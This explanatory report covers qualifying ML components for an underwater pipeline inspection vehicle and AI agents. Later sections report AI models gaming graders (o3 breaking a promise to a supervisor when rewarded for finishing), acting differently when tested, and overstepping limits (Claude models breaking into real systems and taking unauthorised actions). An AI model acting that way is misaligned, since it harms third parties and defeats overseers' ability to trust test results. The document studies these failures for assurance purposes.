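In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022) tried to include the operational profile in the calculation. Their model estimates the probability that a classifier will mislabel its next input. The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory funded the work and two of its staff co-wrote the paper, though it does not represent the Ministry of Defence's views.

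Engineers first divide all possible inputs into small cells. They estimate how likely each cell is in real use, then test random variations within the cell to find how often the classifier is wrong. If cell i has probability Opᵢ and error rate λᵢ, the overall error rate is

λ = Σ Opᵢλᵢ.

This is the same sum that engineers can use for exposed and buried pipe, but here they do not have to name the conditions, because a cell is a small neighbourhood of similar images. This helps when the errors depend on something nobody can describe, although engineers still need data from that part of the profile.

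Each cell has to be small enough that every input in it has the same correct label. Dong and colleagues rely on earlier research that found a minimum distance between images of different classes in real datasets. For a problem with two numbers as input, they divided a square into 250 × 250 cells and tested them all. A colour image of 256 × 256 pixels has 196,608 numbers, so nobody could test every cell. For such images, they used another network to compress each image to eight numbers, estimated the operational profile from those numbers, and tested a random sample of cells around images rebuilt from them.

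### From a hazard to an estimate

Dong and colleagues applied the model to a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a route, inspects equipment and docks by itself. Its detector recognises six objects, including a pipe. They trained the detector on images from a large simulated pool and tested the vehicle in a simulated copy of their laboratory's wave tank.

The analysis started with the mission's requirements that the vehicle must not miss important equipment, hit anything, come too close to equipment or fail to dock. It then used HAZOP to examine how data passing between parts of the vehicle could go wrong. A wrong value from the detector to the path planner could make the vehicle steer erratically, come too close to the equipment, hit it or fail to inspect it. Suggested safeguards included acoustic guidance, a minimum reliability for the classifier, and keeping a greater distance when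 the vehicle is uncertain.

Next they traced the events leading from each cause to its effect and combined these chains into a fault tree, a diagram that shows which smaller failures lead to an accident. If either of two failures can cause the next event, engineers join them with an OR gate and, for rare failures, can roughly add their probabilities. If both must happen, engineers use an AND gate and multiply the probabilities, provided the failures are independent. Engineers can also work backwards from a tolerable accident rate to set a target for each component.

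For example, suppose an operator tolerates one loss of safe distance in 10,000 missions, and the echo sounder fails to stop the vehicle in 1 percent of cases. The detector may then send the vehicle too close once in 100 missions. If each mission includes 50 approaches to equipment, the target is at most one dangerous error in 5,000 approaches. Engineers would need about 15,000 independent approaches without such an error to support it. (These figures are invented.)

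Dong and colleagues could not complete this step with real numbers. They proposed using the safety records of human divers and operators of remotely controlled vehicles as the standard, but warned that such records may be lacking and urged the industry to collect them. They estimated the classifier's error rate but had no target to compare it with. The estimate also covers only wrong labels. They left for later work errors in an object's position, such as a pipe marked in the wrong place, and errors in the timing of detections and the tracking of objects.

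### Training for robustness

They also tested whether adversarial training would help, in which developers alter training images to cause errors and train the network to give the right answer anyway. For the underwater vehicle, this lowered the estimated error rate, but the detector's average precision for pipes in ordinary test images fell from 0.97 to 0.91.

The results were worse for a real ground vehicle that recognises five kinds of road sign. Adversarial training cut its detector's mean average precision from 0.98 to nearly 0.81, and precision for one-way signs fell from 0.99 to 0.52 on the test images. Dong and colleagues concluded that losing too much ordinary accuracy can outweigh the gain in robustness and make the component less reliable. An operator that asked suppliers only for resistance to small image changes could therefore get a detector that misses more pipe.

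### What the cell model assumes

Dong and colleagues list seven assumptions:

1. The minimum distance between classes exists, and engineers can estimate it from the data.
2. The data represent the operational profile.
3. Everything in a small enough cell has the same correct label.
4. The classifier does better than random guessing in every cell.
5. Inputs are evenly spread within each cell.
6. The estimates for different cells are independent.
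7. For images, the choice of which cells to sample is the main source of uncertainty.

They acknowledge that the second assumption may not hold, because developers often collect equal numbers of examples from each class, and that the sixth is hard to justify in practice. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021), which presents an earlier version of the model, notes that ordinary accuracy testing also assumes that the test set represents real use. The second assumption is therefore no worse than the one behind a normal test score, and engineers can adjust the weights if they know how real use differs from the test set.

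The fourth assumption may cause more trouble. Most cells contain no labelled data, so engineers treat the classifier's most common answer in each of those cells as correct. If the classifier is consistently wrong in a cell, the model counts the wrong answer as right and records few errors. A detector that never recognises pipe covered in mussels could therefore look reliable in the cells that contain such pipe.

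The two-number examples are consistent with this concern. In the first, the classifier got 1.8 percent of the test points wrong, but the model estimated 0.49 percent. With sparser training data, the test error was 8 percent and the estimate 0.83 percent. With denser data, they were much closer, at 0.79 and 0.52 percent. Dong and colleagues attribute the low estimates to the classifiers' robustness. But if the test points follow the operational profile, the test error and the model estimate the same quantity. In that case, a gap that grows when data are scarce suggests that the empty cells make the classifier look better than it is.

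Later work on independence examines similar doubts about software tests in general, but no published study seems to compare this model's estimates with failures counted in real use. Dong and colleagues planned a trial in a physical wave tank, which would be a useful start. A stronger test would estimate a detector's error rate before a series of missions and compare it with the rate people find by labelling the images afterwards.

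### Records from real use

Operators can add to the evidence after deployment, but only if they record enough detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that either lets a car continue or intervenes. The monitor can make two types of error, intervening needlessly or failing to intervene when it should, and a log may record an error without its type.

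An assessor who knows only that one error occurred can regain confidence after enough further successes. If the assessor also knows the type of error, even unlimited successes may not be enough when the assessor's prior belief concerns only the total error rate. Such a belief leaves open the possibility that a good monitor never intervenes needlessly, and a single needless intervention would rule that monitor out. If the assessor can justify a minimum probability for each type of error, a finite number of successes is again enough. This case is extreme, but it shows how a vague log can make a component look better than a detailed log would. Salako and Muhammad also caution that independence is "only approximate, at best" for a monitor's successive decisions.

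Public records of self-driving cars show how much uneven data can matter. Companies that test these cars in California report "disengagements", when a car leaves autonomous mode. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, reanalysed 479 of them from December 2017 to November 2019. They estimated how each company's rate per mile changed from month to month:

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Estimated monthly change in rate |
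|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% |

A fall of 2.1 percent a month would reduce Waymo's disengagement rate by about 40 percent over two years. The simplest analysis assumes that disengagements are independent, but Waymo's monthly counts had about twice the variance that this assumption predicts. After Pan and colleagues allowed for the extra variance, they found that the data were consistent with anything from a fall of about 5 percent a month to a rise of about 1 percent, so they could not distinguish Waymo's apparent improvement from no change. Cruise and Pony AI still showed a clear improvement.

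Waymo may still have improved, but the data were too uneven to settle the question. Its rate was the lowest of the four. With twice the variance, two years of records gave about as much information as one year of evenly varying ones. Pan and colleagues did not identify the cause of the extra variance, but they suggest that clustered months or changes in routes and fleets could explain it. Their analysis ignores differences between individual cars.

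Even a clear fall in disengagements would be weak evidence of safety, because the count omits dangerous behaviour that did not lead to a takeover. A company could also lower its rate by choosing easier roads. Zhao and colleagues consider such trends useful for planning but unsuitable for supporting safety claims.

The pipeline operator could keep better records by logging, for each mission, the detector's version, the distance inspected, the seabed conditions, and every missed, false or misplaced detection. It could count a continuous gap in detection as one event instead of hundreds of failed images. People would also need to check a random sample of the footage, since the vehicle cannot log errors it does not detect.

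## What if the model keeps changing or has no fixed task?

An operator's records from real use describe one version of the detector on the seabeds where it has worked. If engineers retrain the detector or the operator sends it to a new field, someone has to decide which records still count as evidence. The nuclear industry's approach is to freeze the model and qualify each version. DNV instead recommends, in DNV-RP-0671 and later publications, continuing assurance for as long as the system is in use.

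### Freezing the model or assuring it continuously

When a model is frozen, ENIQ expects its performance in the trials to carry over unchanged to real inspections, because the software is the same. However, a frozen detector can't learn from new data between versions. Each new version also needs its own tests. At Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, for example, a newer weld model found more flaws but made more false calls.

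Continuous assurance is closer to freezing the model than it sounds. DNV (2023) asked for assurance "continuously or at least with the same frequency as the system changes". If engineers retrain the pipeline detector once a year, that could mean a new assessment once a year, which freezing also requires. The approaches differ mainly in what happens between versions. An operator who only freezes the model assumes that the seabed will stay the same, while DNV (2026) calls for real-time monitoring and regular updates to the evidence.

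### Can one data point void a certificate?

DNV claims that each new data point could invalidate a certificate. That applies to a detector that keeps learning at sea. If the detector is frozen, whether new data could invalidate the certificate depends on what was certified.

Suppose the detector is certified to miss the pipe in at most 3 percent of images, and it missed the pipe in 20 of 1,000 test images. One more miss raises the measured rate from 2.0 to 2.1 percent, which is still within the limit. Now suppose the certified limit is one miss in 10,000, based on 30,000 independent images without a miss. A miss in the next image raises the 95 percent upper limit on the miss rate to about 1.6 in 10,000, so the evidence no longer supports the certificate. A single data point can therefore undermine a certificate even when the model is frozen, but only if the certificate depended on having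 no misses in the test and somebody checks the new image and notices the miss.

An image can also show that the surroundings have changed. If the detector is certified for clean pipe and the camera records a stretch covered in mussels, the certificate doesn't apply to that stretch, even if the detector finds the pipe. In stable conditions, a certificate for a frozen detector could reasonably last for years.

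### What should trigger requalification?

Pan and colleagues consider evidence valid only while the conditions behind it stay materially the same. They want engineers to document every change and retest whatever it affects. For the pipeline detector, the triggers might include:

| Trigger | What engineers can keep | What they should repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained weights | Tests of the camera and echo sounder; labelled images that played no part in training | All tests of the detector and of the vehicle steering by it |
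| New onboard computer | Accuracy results, if the outputs match on stored images | Timing tests |
| New camera | Tests of the echo sounder | Accuracy tests with images from the new camera |
| New field or season | Tests of hardware and timing | Accuracy tests in the new conditions |
| Unexplained rise in errors | Nothing that depends on the detector, until someone finds the cause | The tests that the cause affects |

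Under ENIQ, a new qualification may need no practical trials if the network has already worked in similar settings and the operator can show that its input data have not changed. This is much easier to show for a reactor lid than for a seabed.

Engineers can also carry some statistical evidence over to a retrained version. Let d be the share of images on which the old and new versions disagree about whether a pipe is present. The new version's error rate is then at most

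e(new) ≤ e(old) + d,

because where the versions agree, the new one is wrong only if the old one was. Engineers can measure d without labelling any images. If the old version was wrong on 1 percent of images and the two disagree on 0.5 percent, the new version is wrong on at most 1.5 percent of similar images, apart from sampling error. But if the claim is one failure in 10,000, a disagreement of 0.5 percent is 50 times too large, and the engineers need to test the new version from scratch.

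After release, the operator can treat retraining as a repair and compare failure rates before and after it, as Pan and colleagues suggest. The comparison is difficult when there are few failures. Suppose the detector lost the pipe ten times in the 1,000 km before retraining and four times in the next 1,000 km. If the losses are independent and retraining made no difference, four or fewer of the 14 losses would still fall in the second 1,000 km about 9 percent of the time.

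### Approving changes in advance

Manufacturers normally need new authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to make a significant change to a medical device. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

In its guidance on such plans for AI, finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the specific changes they intend to make. It also asks them to write a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing the result and releasing the update, with acceptance criteria set beforehand. They then assess the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together. The changes have to keep the device within its intended use.

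An offshore operator could write a similar plan for the detector. The plan might allow retraining on new images from the same region, with the same camera and network design. Each new version could miss the pipe in no more than 3 percent of 2,000 fresh images, with separate limits for exposed and buried pipe. If a new version failed, the old one would stay in service. Using the detector to find power cables would be a new task, requiring a new qualification.

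The plan's criteria should compare every version with the one originally approved. If each version is instead allowed to be half a percentage point worse than the one before, six updates could add three percentage points to the miss rate without violating the plan. The plan should also limit the number of attempts, because if an operator keeps submitting inadequate versions, one may eventually pass by chance.

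Such a plan suits changes that engineers can describe beforehand. It suits a detector that learns continuously at sea only if each update is tested before the vehicle uses it. For systems that modify themselves, Pan and colleagues want every saved update to have a version number and independent tests, and a human to confirm important ones. They warn that a higher score after an update may come from exploiting the evaluation rather than from improvement.

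### Models without a fixed task

A change control plan assumes that the task stays the same, but a general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, has no single task. Developers train it on a wide range of material, and users decide what to ask.

Suppose the pipeline operator adds an AI agent, here a language model that uses software tools to read the detector's reports, search the maintenance records and order repeat inspections. Engineers could not list every request the crew might make. The operating envelope would also have to include any text that might appear in a maintenance record, and nobody can limit that text the way they limit depth or current.

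The practical solution is to qualify one use of the model. The operator could limit the agent to choosing which stretches of pipe to inspect again, using fixed instructions and a fixed set of records. Pan and colleagues similarly want measured results for the exact configuration that goes into service. Restricting the model in this way gives up much of the flexibility that makes a general-purpose model attractive, but it lets engineers write down the model's function.

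Agents also need a broader definition of failure. Pan and colleagues count a correct answer as a failure if it rests on invented facts, and they count declining to answer as a success when information is missing. They recommend measuring how often an agent succeeds in all of several repeated trials. An agent that succeeds in 95 percent of independent trials will complete ten in a row only about 60 percent of the time.

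### A failure analysis for AI agents

Pan and colleagues adapt FMEA to agents by sorting failures into four levels:

| Level | What fails | Example for the inspection agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical component | The model, its data or the supporting software | It retrieves an outdated repair procedure |
| 2. Operational loop | The checks and stopping rules | It keeps ordering the same inspection |
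| 3. Agentic conduct | The limits on what the agent may do | It sends the vehicle outside the permitted area |
| 4. Network and governance | The links between agents, or human oversight | A second agent approves the order using the same wrong record |

One incident can involve several levels. Their worksheet lists the causes of each failure mode, the signals that would reveal it and the controls against it.

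One row covers unsafe actions, at levels 2 and 3. The causes include unclear procedures, excessive permissions, a mistaken target and no way to undo an action. Suppose a crew member asks the agent to "recheck section 12", but two pipelines have a section 12. The agent picks the wrong one and sends the vehicle into an area where divers are working. A mismatch between the target and the authorised task would be a warning signal. Pan and colleagues recommend minimal permissions, human confirmation, a way to reverse actions, and an independent gate that the agent cannot bypass. On the ship, the gate could be a short program that rejects any order outside the day's approved area. The gate would stop this order, but a crew member would have to catch a mistaken order inside the approved area.

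Another row covers tests that affect real systems, at levels 3 and 4. This can happen when engineers reduce the safeguards for a test, leave a network connection open, or use a simulated target that overlaps with a real one. For example, the operator might test the agent in a simulator whose command link still reaches the real vehicle. Signals include attempts to probe live systems and network traffic that leaves the test environment. Controls include a list of permitted destinations, a check of each target, and automatic isolation. Valve tests also need a safe rig, but an agent, unlike a valve, can use an open network connection.

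Like the ML FMEA for the training process, the worksheet leaves the ratings to the team. Pan and colleagues suggest estimating risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity, but warn that a few violations may be catastrophic while most are harmless. Suppose 99 percent of violations have a severity of 1 and the rest a severity of 1,000. The severe ones account for about 91 percent of the risk, but a test that produced ten violations would have only about a 10 percent chance of including a severe one. Records from real use could help, but Pan and colleagues found no collection that links agents' failures to how much people used the agents, so nobody can calculate reliable failure rates.

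### Vision-language models under water

Two 2026 studies with DNV tested general-purpose models on a task similar to the pipeline detector's. Vision-language models accept an image and a written instruction, and many answer in text. An operator could ask one to look for a pipe without first training it on labelled images of pipes.

*Assessing Vision-Language Models for Perception in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* compared four open models of about 7 billion parameters each. The researchers gave them 15,822 images from two public datasets, TrashCan and SeaClear, and asked them to list the animals, vegetation, objects and trash in each one. They used the same instruction throughout and no extra training. They scored the answers with F1, which combines precision P (the share of reported items that are correct) and recall R (the share of actual items that the model reports) as 2PR/(P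 + R). The table gives the F1 scores for both datasets together, and the average gap between each model's confidence and its performance:

| Model | Overall | Trash | Objects | Animals | Vegetation | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Qwen | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.48 |
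| LLaVA | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.58 |

LLaVA was the most confident model and had the lowest overall score, so an operator should not choose a model by its confidence. BLIP had the best overall score and the smallest confidence gap, but the researchers are too generous in calling it "a reliable choice for deployment" on that basis. Its F1 scores were 0.72 on TrashCan and 0.80 on SeaClear. A program that always answered "trash" would score about 0.80 and 0.87, because trash appears in 67 percent of the TrashCan images and 77 percent of the SeaClear images. A confidence gap of 0.25 is also large for a robot that has to decide when to trust its camera.

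In the later study, Yousaf and colleagues searched for small image changes. Their guided search did significantly better than random search on 16 of 30 images for CLIP and worse on one. For BLIP, it did better on 11 and worse on seven.

The random search is more informative for qualification because it shows how often ordinary changes within the stated limits affect the output. One random change altered BLIP's object counts in 37.8 percent of cases, and six changes together did so in 58.8 percent. CLIP's failure rate depended heavily on the definition of failure. With one random change, its confidence shifted by at least 1 percent in 42.9 percent of cases, but never by as much as 5 percent. A qualification plan would therefore have to set the threshold beforehand and justify it by what the robot does with the output.

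Neither study looked for pipelines, and results from small open models are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. The first study also used only one instruction. If an operator reworded it, the scores might change, so the wording belongs in the qualified configuration along with the weights.

### When behaviour depends on the grader

Software can behave differently under test, unlike a valve, which leaks or holds whether or not anyone is measuring it. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during them. Engineers designed that software to cheat, but a language model may come to behave differently under test without anyone intending it.

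This can happen through reinforcement learning, in which a program called a grader scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A model can score well by doing what its developers want or by doing whatever the grader seems likely to reward. Both produce the same outputs as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so ordinary tests cannot distinguish them.

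In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate them. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing tasks and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then received a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular editing tool, even though breaking the promise would let them finish the task.

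The researchers used early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training, with about 300 trials in each condition. The table shows how often each version broke the promise:

| Version | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In their coding-style tests, Højmark and colleagues replaced honesty with trivial choices, such as single or double quotation marks. They converted each rate p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because a rate near 0 or 100 percent has little room to change. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions followed the grader more on average, while results for conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets, and results were mixed on the other two.

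To check the method, they trained three other models, each to favour a known party: the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party, but the model trained to favour users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four task sets. The researchers attribute this to incomplete training, which is plausible, but the method might also exaggerate the grader's influence.

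The experiment shows that what a model has learned about scoring can greatly change its behaviour on the same task. If a qualification test resembled the honesty condition and real use resembled the other condition, the test would predict a failure rate of 9 percent when the true rate was 87 percent. Running more trials would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it. But the researchers planted the information about the grader and used model versions without safety training, so the results do not show how often released models behave this way.

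The pipeline detector is much less exposed to this problem. It learns from labelled images and receives only images in use. If it performs better in a test tank than at sea, the likely explanation is ordinary distribution shift. The inspection agent is a greater concern because it reads text that may reveal whether it is in a test.

### Tests that reached real systems

Four incidents in 2026 raised a different doubt about tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the AI company's Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models had instructions describing a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic had also left out the safeguards it includes with released models, as is usual in these tests.

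Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had already blamed poor operational security, "motivated reasoning", and the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

These cases show that a false statement in the test instructions can have real consequences, but they don't establish how the models would behave in normal use. If the models acted recklessly because their instructions described a simulation, the tests may overstate the danger in normal use. This would be the opposite of the error in the grader experiment, where a test could make a model look too safe. But a model that ignores evidence about its surroundings in a test might also ignore it in normal use.

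The cases do not provide a failure rate either. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but this search missed some tests with internet access. After finding a fourth incident, it searched about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a filter had flagged. This larger search found the four known cases and no others of similar or worse severity. Dividing four by 481 million would be misleading, because the search covered many kinds of work where a break-in may have been impossible.

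In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 11 to 35 percent if the runs were independent. This time the testers had deliberately allowed internet access. The rate applies to a hacking task without the usual safeguards, so it cannot predict what the same model would do when planning pipeline inspections.

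XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the cause was improved training or awareness of being tested. The lower rate of bad behaviour is evidence for qualifying the models if it came from training, but it may disappear in use if they recognised the test.

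### METR's review

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has examined how Anthropic argues that its models are safe enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) resembles a safety case. In it, Anthropic claims that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intend) is very unlikely. Anthropic lists as one limitation that its models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

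*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's view of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less weight to safeguards and training. METR found Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

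Engineers are familiar with the argument that a system is acceptable because its abilities are too limited to do much damage. They might accept an unreliable vehicle, for example, because it is too light to damage the pipe. This argument depends less on whether the model behaves well in tests, though a model could also hide its abilities from testers. Engineers need to renew the argument whenever a more capable model arrives, so a gain in ability is another trigger for requalification.

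METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so its review is evidence about the quality of the company's argument, not about whether any model behaves differently under test. Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but the reviewers say the company redacted nothing and their conclusions did not change. The Swedish Qualification Centre had stronger evidence about the crack-finding network because it could use the results of a blind trial.

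### Testing the inspection agent

The pipeline operator could check whether the agent behaves differently when tested by giving it the same requests with and without signs of a test, such as the word "simulator" in a file name. If the agent exceeded its limits in 2 of 200 runs with these signs and 14 of 200 without them, the lower rate would be a poor guide to real use. Equal rates would be reassuring, but the agent might still respond to a sign that nobody thought to remove.

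The operator could also check a random sample of the agent's orders from real missions, though a small sample would probably miss rare violations. The program that rejects orders outside the approved area is easier to qualify, because it applies the same rule in a test and at sea.
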